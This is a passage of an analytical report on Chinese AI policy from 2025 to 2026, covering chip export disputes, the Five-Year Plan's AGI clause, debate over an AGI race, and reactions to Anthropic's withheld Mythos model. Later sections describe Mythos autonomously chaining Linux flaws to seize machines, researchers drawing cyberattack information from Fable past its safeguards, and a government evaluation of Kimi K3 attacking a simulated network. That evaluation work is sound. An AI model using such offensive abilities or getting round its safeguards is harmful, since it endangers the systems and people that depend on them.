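On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible "backdoors", hidden features that would let someone track or disable the H20 remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Financial Times reported that some senior leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting and that, according to its sources, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry had responded by looking for ways to restrict purchases. In September the CAC told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

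The timing and the insiders' testimony both suggest feedback, but Chinese regulators had opposed the H20 before Lutnick commented on it. In September 2024, news reports described officials urging companies to choose Chinese chips instead. In March 2025, the NDRC was promoting energy-efficiency rules that the H20 did not meet. Both episodes fit the rival explanation that Beijing wanted to protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Every H20 that Alibaba bought was a possible lost sale for Huawei and kept Alibaba's engineers writing software for Nvidia's chips.

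The two explanations are compatible. Lutnick had publicly described the dependence that Chinese planners wanted to escape, so officials who already favoured domestic chips could quote him to colleagues who worried about slowing down the laboratories. The backdoor charge also had a source in Washington, where members of Congress had proposed location tracking for exported chips. American statements probably made the August guidance quicker and harsher, but they are unlikely to have created the policy.

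### The H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20 and well suited to training. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), Nvidia may sell China no more than half the volume it sells to American customers, it must check who the buyers are, and the US government takes 25 percent of the sales price. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, was appalled and told the *New York Times* that "China's leaders can't believe their luck."

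Beijing approved some chip imports, but with conditions meant to preserve the push for self-reliance. By late February 2026 no chips had arrived, because American security reviews were unfinished and Chinese import rules were pending. In May nine types of Chinese AI chip, including models from Huawei and Alibaba, passed a government security review that opened the way to wider use in sensitive sectors. Shipments of the approved imports had still not begun in June, which Bloomberg interpreted as a sign that Beijing was growing more confident in Chinese chips.

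Beijing's caution over the H200 is evidence for the protection theory. If hurt pride had been the main obstacle to buying the H20, the offer of a much better chip should have removed most of that obstacle. But American reviews caused some of the delay, and Washington was still withholding its newest chips, so Chinese officials could have seen the H200 as another second-best offer.

Arcesati thinks Beijing was choosing to let companies use some foreign chips for demanding work while Huawei and other Chinese firms caught up and gained customers. That would explain why Beijing neither banned the H200 outright nor hurried to import it. If the leadership had cared only about training the best models quickly, it would presumably have taken as many H200s as Washington offered.

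Companies adapted to what officials wanted. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that ByteDance was spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips to reduce geopolitical risk and because Beijing had called for it. The shift was a reasonable precaution even without Beijing's call, since Washington had already stopped H20 sales once at short notice.

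### Cheap power for less efficient chips

The switch to Chinese chips raised electricity bills. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more power than the H20 to produce the same amount of text. After technology companies complained, local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia in effect paid part of the cost of Beijing's chip policy. They cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used foreign ones.

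China can handle this more easily than most countries because it has been adding power stations and grid capacity quickly. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) forecast that power demand from Chinese data centres would rise by 25 percent in 2025. The government is responding by putting more data centres near wind and solar farms in places such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang. In April 2026 it made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power, telecommunications, underground pipelines and logistics.

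By June 2026 China had 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity for AI, up 177 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The total is a poor measure of China's capacity to train frontier models, because it combines computers all over the country, while training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips, usually in one place. DeepSeek, for example, could not easily train its next model on spare machines in a dozen provinces, although a hospital can run a chatbot from a distant data centre.

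### Huawei's chips and the shortage in late 2026

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. Chinese engineers told Graylin in July 2026 that the chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one engineer rated them below Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of them so that they work like one large computer. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train models, and a less effective way to reduce the cost of running them. Huawei planned to release the full system in the last quarter of 2026.

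Most frontier training in July still used Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies accessed through partners abroad. Moonshot had allegedly used some in Southeast Asia. Zhipu, however, had trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. Graylin and colleagues write that laboratories had learned to manage the shortage of computing power, though engineers were spending much of their time adapting models to Chinese chips. Several people in the industry also told Graylin that the American controls made AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power would cut back on testing. A company that needs the same chips for testing and training does face that trade-off, though people in the industry had an obvious interest in criticising the controls.

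Money can't quickly solve the chip shortage. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, points out that China may not make enough chips for the state's own data-centre plan, let alone for private companies. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, was likely to expand its most advanced production in Shanghai, and the government was helping to decide which chip designers would get the capacity. But progress is slow without the best foreign equipment. Graylin's contacts thought China was about five years from having its own usable machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits.

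By November, companies also had less access to advanced computing power in foreign data centres, whether they rented or built them, according to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. He expected training to suffer and Tencent's next model to take longer, but he thought Chinese chips could fully support running models (Zheng 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*).

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might reduce its long-term building plans because of new export rules on computing power. He forecast that its cloud business would grow by 30 to 45 percent in the next financial year, down from the 50 percent Alibaba had previously expected. But Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design. Wang Hanxing (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, calls this a landmark, because Chinese companies had usually trained models on foreign chips and used domestic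 ones only to run them. Alibaba's next chip, the Zhenwu V900, should be three times as powerful as the current one, and the company expects to start mass production in early 2027.

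## August 2025 to March 2026: AI Plus, the Five-Year Plan and the dispute over AGI

In August 2025 the State Council published its opinion on AI Plus, and in March 2026 China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. The two documents are the fullest official account of what Beijing wants from AI since the 2017 plan, and both deal mostly with applications. But the five-year plan also includes a clause on exploring paths to tongyong rengong zhineng, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Analysts disagree about how much the clause matters and whether China has joined the race to AGI that American officials and companies often describe.

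### What the State Council asked for

The AI Plus opinion, which Geopolitechs translated on the night it came out, covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. It calls for AI to help breed crops, teach children, assist doctors in local clinics, care for the elderly and warn of disasters. It also calls for AI to speed up scientific discovery and change how philosophers do research. Officials are to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation towards areas that create them.

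The State Council wants the "adoption rate" of new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035. The State Council doesn't say in the opinion what the percentages measure. Geopolitechs takes them to mean people, so that AI would become a daily necessity for more than 70 percent of the population within about two years. The Chinese term, pujilü, gives this reading some support, because official statistics use it for the share of people who are online.

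But officials could also count the companies that use an AI agent, or the new phones and cars with AI built in, and would get very different results. The drafters' examples of intelligent terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, smart homes and wearable devices, so someone who buys a new phone might count as an adopter without ever using its AI assistant.

Arcesati considers the figures aspirational and thinks they signal to party officials and companies where Beijing expects them to focus their efforts. Provinces and ministries then write the detailed plans. The 2017 plan worked in much the same way, through mayors' career incentives. A vague percentage is of little use for managing the work, but it is a decent signal because officials in a fishing county and in Shenzhen can both claim progress towards it. The risk is that they will measure that progress by counting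 devices. Arcesati would rather measure productivity per worker than the number of robots in factories.

Frontier models appear later in the opinion, under supporting capabilities. The State Council wanted deeper basic theory, new model architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models. It backed "multi-path" exploration, which suggests that officials did not want to rely only on making language models bigger. The passage on foundation models does not mention AGI. The State Council also encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and teachers' assessments.

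The opinion came out a month after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, whose title included the words "Winning the Race". The premier had already used the AI Plus slogan in March 2024, before Trump's election, so it did not originate as a reply to the US plan.

### The priorities in the five-year plan

The legislature passed the five-year plan on 12 March 2026. A box in the plan repeats the six AI Plus fields with examples, including forecasting the output of wind and solar farms and using robots for dangerous jobs or jobs that employers can't fill. The box contains no adoption targets. The chapter on regulation calls for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

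Foreign coverage emphasized the Five-Year Plan's promise to use "extraordinary measures". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects the promise with China's bid to lead in AI and quantum technology. The plan lists chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing as the areas for these measures. Chips and software matter to AI, but the drafters were concerned with what China can't yet make for itself. AI appears in the next passage, among the fields for strategic research. The plan's call to seize the "commanding heights" of AI refers to industrial applications.

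The plan is also more cautious than AI Plus about very large computing clusters, which companies need to train the biggest models. In August 2025 the State Council wanted to speed up their deployment, whereas the five-year plan uses the verb lunzheng, which means to examine whether a project is justified. The bilingual text of *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* translates this as "demonstration and construction", but Euclera's "feasibility studies" is closer. If leaders had already decided to reach AGI by training ever larger models, they would presumably no longer have been examining whether the clusters were justified. By June, however, planners were drafting the 2 trillion yuan data-centre programme.

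Readers disagreed about the plan's tone. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the business magazine Caixin, finds it "remarkably subdued" on AI for a country whose developers were behind seven of the 28 smartest language models on one index. Researchers cited by MIT FutureTech thought it sounded confident, because Chinese planners no longer seemed preoccupied with catching up. The two impressions are compatible, since the drafters seem confident about Chinese technology in general but reserved about what AI models will become.

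### One clause and its translations

The disputed clause is in chapter 12, at the end of a sentence that encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and swarm intelligence. In Chinese it reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径. An English report on the draft, Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), has "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Euclera has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", although nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "actively". The bilingual version has "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese allows both "towards", which implies that general AI is still to be reached, and "for", which could mean improving something that already exists.

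Zilan Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the phrase now means AGI. The plan's next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models (tongyong da moxing), so the drafters seem to have meant two different things. This isn't conclusive, because tongyong plainly means the opposite of "specialised" in that sentence and could mean the same a line earlier. But by March 2026 Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose chatbots for more than two years, so it would be odd for the government to propose exploring how to build them. Together with Xinhua's wording, this makes AGI the more likely meaning, though probably in a looser sense than American laboratories use.

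Analysts also disagree about whether the mention was new. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* acknowledges a brief Politburo mention in 2023 and describes the new wording as deliberately cautious, implying neither a date nor confidence in any single route. The same Chinese phrase was already in the 2017 plan. Three months after the new plan came out, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies wrote in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. He may have read the phrase as general-purpose AI, or he may not have thought one clause worth mentioning. Neither explanation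 suggests that Beijing had told its scholars that AGI was now a national mission.

The plan makes firmer commitments on other technologies. It sets a target of 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G, and calls for experiments with burning fusion fuel and for a fault-tolerant quantum computer. It sets no number, date or dedicated project for AGI. The plan's box on frontier technology also leaves AGI out of its AI entry, which covers chips, software, model architecture, interpretable algorithms and safety. The box's entry on brain science calls for building "brain-like" general intelligent systems. This engineering goal is perhaps more ambitious than the plan's better-known clause on AGI, but it belongs to a long-standing Chinese research programme in neuroscience.

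### Military buyers

Tenders are a better guide than plans to what the armed forces want from large models. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had seen about a dozen tenders issued that year by Chinese military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. City governments had also rushed to use DeepSeek that spring, so its fame may have influenced military buyers too. A tender doesn't prove that anyone delivered a working system. It also reveals little about AGI, because a unit that wants software to sort reports or plan routes can use an existing model, and the military can download DeepSeek's weights like anyone else.

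### The case that Beijing wants AGI

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls AGI a top-priority project of the party's planners. The paper was written in October 2025, five months before the five-year plan, and its best evidence comes from local government. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. It was to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human being. In May 2023 the city issued measures to promote AGI that included shared computing power, open training data and tests for general intelligence. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied,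 spatial and brain-inspired intelligence.

The city of Beijing's 2023 measures also contain the phrase 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths toward AGI", which is almost the same as the five-year plan's clause. Two sets of drafters could have chosen such plain words independently, but the resemblance makes a domestic origin for the clause quite likely. If there was a foreign stimulus, it probably came earlier. The city published its measures less than six months after ChatGPT's release, and the Politburo mention dates from the same year.

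Johnson's reading of the central government's documents is less convincing, because he often finds AGI in texts that don't mention it. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech to the Politburo, but thinks the speech presupposed it. When the industry ministry discussed general-purpose large models for factories in June 2025, he concluded that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. He describes the AI Plus opinion's research models and "AI-native" companies as "AGI-adjacent". By that standard, almost any ambitious AI policy would count as a bid for AGI. Some of the local evidence is ambiguous too. Anhui province's "general AI" competition attracted more than 300 teams, but its prizes included subsidies for projects that settled in the province, which is how Chinese local governments promote most industries.

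American researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have found other state-backed work on AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, describes leading state-funded institutes that are trying to reach AGI by putting AI into real environments, with Wuhan as the test bed. The AI starts with values chosen by the party and learns as it goes. This is good evidence that the state pays for AGI research, but it doesn't show how high AGI ranks among the many things the state pays for.

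### The case that the race is American

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race "powerful, yet misleading" and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have built and promoted almost the entire story that China is racing them to superintelligence. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that many who promote the story have a motive, because they stand to gain from investment and lighter regulation.

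American talk of an AI race is common. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both argued that democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states do. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare". The journalists whom Transformer cites found that President Biden's senior officials had privately related every move on AI to beating China.

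On the Chinese side, the case is based on what officials and companies emphasise. Qian notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds a similar view. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes companies competing on other things, such as getting more out of each chip, winning users abroad with open models, and building AI into cars, phones and robots.

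China could have joined the race to AGI even if Americans invented it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* limits its claim to how China talks and behaves "at any rate in public", and a state that wanted to surprise its rivals would be unlikely to announce its plans. Chinese priorities also partly reflect a shortage of chips. Brookings describes China's approach as partly a matter of necessity. A company that can't buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips will naturally become interested in efficiency, so its behaviour today reveals little about what it, or the government, would do with enough chips.

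### Pursuing applications and the frontier together

Many analysts reject the idea that China is choosing between AGI and applications. Eric Schmidt warned in 2017 that China would dominate AI, and by 2025 he was praising it for applying the technology while Americans fixated on AGI. CSET agreed that China was ahead in spreading AI through society, but said the country had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. Arcesati thinks Xi "wants it all": new industries, self-sufficiency in chips, and traditional factories upgraded with AI.

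The two aims can support each other. Customers bring in money and show developers where a model fails, and a better model then opens up new uses. The five-year plan calls for general and industry-specific models to develop in parallel and for valuable applications to drive improvements in the models. Johnson also believes that frontier research and applications reinforce each other, but unlike the others, he makes AGI the purpose of the whole system.

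Later in 2026, an article in The Wire China argued that two new state-of-the-art models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, had shocked people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't focused on frontier AI. It blamed the mistake on analysts who had taken Beijing's interest in economic growth as proof that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

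Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 are good evidence of what the companies wanted and could do, but weaker evidence of what the leadership wanted, since Moonshot and Z.ai also need strong models to compete for customers. The view that Beijing is pursuing both goals fits the official texts better than the alternatives do, but it is also harder to disprove, because a subsidy for either hospital chatbots or basic research would confirm it. It is best tested when the goals conflict. Chips that run a city's chatbot can't train the next model at the same time, and neither AI Plus nor the five-year plan settles which use should come first.

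### AGI from the bottom up

Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She says the interest comes mainly from scientists and companies and is slowly reaching top leaders. Many of these scientists picture AGI differently from their American counterparts. American laboratories increasingly expect to reach it by having AI write the code for better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began working on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects models to learn first from people, then from virtual worlds and finally from the physical world through robots. Andrew Yao also considers embodied AI crucial, though he thinks large models will remain the foundation.

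This theory suits China, which has many robot factories and too few advanced chips. Qian thinks necessity, policy and sincere belief have developed together. The theory also lets scientists present AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus. For example, a ministry that pays for robots because the workforce is shrinking may be funding what a professor regards as a step towards human-level intelligence.

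One of these scientists, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at its study session on AI in April 2025. According to Qian, Zheng thinks that besides processing data, AGI must sense its surroundings, including the people in them, and adjust what it does as they change. Qian sees the scientists' influence in the plan's list of multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and compares the list with a 2025 speech on AGI by Ya-qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua. But the 2017 plan already included the Chinese term for swarm intelligence, qunti zhineng, and Pan Yunhe's idea of combining text, images and sound, so the drafters may simply have updated a familiar list.

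Qian's most useful warning is against judging Chinese AI work by its vocabulary. A search of Chinese documents for "AGI" would have missed two developments that many American researchers would call early recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published work on a system that fed records of its own activity back into training and discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither organisation used the term "recursive self-improvement", and the Shanghai institute presented its work partly in terms of the AI Plus adoption targets.

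### Founders and the state

Company founders speak much more freely about AGI than officials do. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has pursued AGI from the start. In January 2026 Tsinghua University's foundation-model laboratory initiated an "AGI-Next" summit, where Tang Jie of Zhipu appeared with senior researchers from Tencent and Alibaba. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* describes the event.

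Wu's statement is weak evidence that the party-state considers AGI attainable and necessary, although Johnson interprets it that way. Wu runs a private company that sells computing power, and widespread superintelligence would require a lot of it. Qian acknowledges that Chinese executives have mixed motives for talking about AGI, including raising money and sounding like the government. Still, the government didn't discourage Wu, and he would probably have avoided the subject if he thought Beijing disliked it. His speech shows that the authorities tolerate the ambition to build AGI. Showing that they share it would require a budget, a deadline or an agency in charge, and none of these had appeared by March 2026.

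### How Chinese readers see the American race

Zhu Songchun wanted China to develop AGI faster. In March 2023, as a member of the body that advises China's legislature, he proposed raising AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* quotes him comparing AGI's influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology. A year later he told Global Times, a party-run newspaper, that China had to win a "crucial technological race" and that training talented people was the key.

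Zhu made his proposal 20 months before the American commission called for its Manhattan Project, so it can't have been a response. He runs an institute that would benefit from such a programme. Rivalry with America strengthened his case for money, but his scientific plan was his own. In an interview translated by CSET, he urged Chinese scientists to think independently and follow an original strategy of "playing Go". Three years after his proposal, the five-year plan mentioned AGI in one clause.

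Some Western researchers had feared that a big American government project would persuade Beijing to start a similar one. A partial test came in November 2025, when President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to combine federal data, computing power and AI models for scientific research. The press called it an AI Manhattan Project. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described it as a nationwide mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. A commentary on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, called the label little more than a "political rallying point". It argued that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough doesn't suit AI, and that getting American companies to share their data would be hard.

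On 23 December, a month after Trump's order, China launched an AI system that can carry out research on its own using the national supercomputing network. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presents it in the headline as an attempt to take on Genesis. But China could hardly have built such a system in a month, and the AI Plus opinion had already listed AI for science as its first field in August. Genesis may still have influenced the launch date or the publicity. Genesis is also an imperfect test of the fear about a Chinese Manhattan Project, because its stated purpose is scientific discovery, not AGI.

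Other scholars described a Chinese course that differs from the American one. Lu thinks the United States is relying on a few companies and one technical route, and could get stuck if that route stops working. In his account, China follows an infrastructure path, building up computing networks, data and applications without betting on a single breakthrough. He sees two drawbacks to this path, rising coordination costs and an unpredictable wait for breakthroughs. He considers both countries' paths rational and ranks neither above the other. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng urges China to compete in third countries by winning them over with open-source technology and low prices, a plan he compares to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. Huang, in an essay in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, defends China's talent for application as a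 strength in its own right and not a sign of weak science.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the race undermines safety because it rewards speed, makes sharing information politically sensitive and leads each government to see the other's precautions as hostile moves. An AI failure could then look like an attack. She proposes small steps, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate during incidents.

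Chinese specialists clearly follow the American debate closely. In March 2026 Fudan published a discussion of *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), a report by the American research organisation RAND, within a few months of its release. But Lu and Xiao wrote in English, partly for Americans, and both had reason to make China sound patient and cooperative. Their essays show which arguments were circulating. Zhu made his proposal in Chinese to people who could influence budgets, so it remains the better guide to what a scientist seeking state money thought would persuade the state.

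## April to August 2026: Restricted American models and open Chinese ones

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company decided not to release it to the public. In June the US government temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were giving away the weights of models that came closer to the American ones than earlier Chinese models had. The US government worried about these models, while the Chinese government worried about Mythos. In July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be both open and under control.

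### What Anthropic held back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. It worked almost entirely without human guidance.

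Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They were to repair the flaws before attackers could find them. None of the partners was Chinese. In its announcement, Anthropic also listed China among the states behind cyberattacks and said that America and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Chinese readers had good grounds to take the announcement either as a safety warning or as a declaration of rivalry.

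### Danger, hoarding or exposure

Few Chinese commentators doubted that the model was dangerous. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translates reactions from the first days, describes the technology press as respectful, if slightly grudging. Some Chinese call Claude "anti-China AI" because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports chip controls and often warns about AI in the hands of dictatorships. But Chinese programmers like the company's coding tools, and a writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold Mythos. An anonymous security researcher told another outlet that half of his profession might as well jump into a river. He admitted he was exaggerating, but he thought attackers would soon no longer need an expert to run an operation, so he considered it sensible to give large companies a head start.

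Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, was more suspicious. It imagined Anthropic running a protection racket, announcing a threat and then selling protection to customers whose values it approved of. It also argued that if American laboratories stopped selling their best models, weaker laboratories could no longer distill them and would struggle even to find out how they worked. Founder Park did not name China, but the laboratories most obviously harmed would be Chinese.

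Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried that Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices were exposed to attack, because they use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. Anthropic's partners could fix their systems early, while Chinese companies would have to find the same flaws on their own. This concern is only partly right, because anyone in China can install a fix for Linux or OpenBSD once the developers publish it. But Chinese users would still learn of the flaws later than the partners did, and nobody with access to Mythos was likely to check software used only in China, except perhaps to attack it.

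In *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”，中国提供新方案* (2026), published in the party-run newspaper Global Times on 27 April, Ma Jun called Mythos a double-edged sword and reported other countries' complaints, including a call by the president of Germany's central bank for wider access. One subheading stated that China must have the same ability. The article's main expert, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that a defender would look like a sieve to an attacker with such a model. He admitted that 360's models were worse than Anthropic's but thought the company's experience with software flaws could make up for much of the difference.

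Zhou's company, 360, had its own product to sell. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reports that 360 had "in recent months" been describing an AI agent for finding software flaws, and that the agent had found close to 1,000. The company had therefore probably started work on it before Anthropic announced Mythos. In June, 360 presented a stronger tool, Tulongfeng, as China's answer to the American model. According to the company, Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, and the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them.

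Quartz (2026) reports that at the launch Zhou, who sits on China's top political advisory body, warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could probe Chinese systems at will while China could not do the same. By then he was calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon", according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. Mythos doesn't seem to have prompted 360 to create its product, but it gave the company a much better argument for it, which Zhou was well placed to make to the government.

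Chinese officials' views are known mainly through unnamed sources. In the spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos and the company refused on the spot, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by August Chinese officials saw the model as a possible offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. The two complaints are consistent, because officials who believe that a model can break into their systems have good reason both to fear it and to want access to it.

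### The American order of June

The export controls of 12 June came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to block hacking and dangerous biology. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the order to Amazon researchers who had used Fable to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised concerns in a letter to Amodei that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

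The order covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method that worried officials as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could do the same. On 26 June the US government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers on 1 July with extra safeguards that pass some security questions to a weaker model.

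The order officially changed little for China, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models there, but many Chinese programmers use Claude anyway. *The Cutoff* (2026), from China AI Dispatch, a newsletter that follows Chinese-language sources, found a discussion of the order spreading quickly on the developers' forum V2EX, where other users were already asking whether Moonshot's latest coding model could replace Claude. Z.ai began offering its new GLM-5.2 to subscribers the day after the order, which was lucky timing, since it must have been preparing the release for months.

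American allies also lost access, which probably helped Chinese companies more. Fortune (2026) reports that Japan was considering turning to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. Anyone who depended on an American model now knew that the US government could cut off their access overnight. They could avoid this risk by downloading a model's weights and running it on their own computers, and the best models available this way were Chinese.

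Chinese commentators mostly saw the controls as hoarding. In *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), an essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club in Beijing, Zhou Li listed them alongside chip controls and the monopoly of standards as American methods for turning a technological lead into hegemony. Chinese officials were themselves discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models that summer, which weakened the charge.

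### The Chinese models that alarmed Washington

GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three in the world on leading tests, according to Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post. Users also called it the first Chinese open-weight model reliable enough for everyday programming. Moonshot followed on 16 July with Kimi K3 and promised the weights within eleven days. DeepSeek had already released a version of V4, which Fortune put roughly level with American models from February and March, and completed V4 Pro in August. Zhou Li gives these figures for the strongest versions, including GLM-5.2's successor:

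| Model | Developer | Parameters | Parameters in use at once | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | About 104 billion | Fourth of 189 models in a general ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About 1.6 trillion | About 49 billion | Close to the best closed models at fixing real software problems |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 743 billion | About 40 billion | 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, ahead of Mythos 5 |

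Kimi K3 is about four times as large as V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Anyone may download K3, but few people can run it, because the most capable open models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity. Most users therefore rent access to these models from companies that have the hardware.

### Testing Kimi K3 as a hacker

A week after Kimi K3 came out, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the first part, the model received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser and had to develop attacks exploiting them. It earned credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored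 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the last step, running code of its own choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

In the second part, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
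| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the top two |

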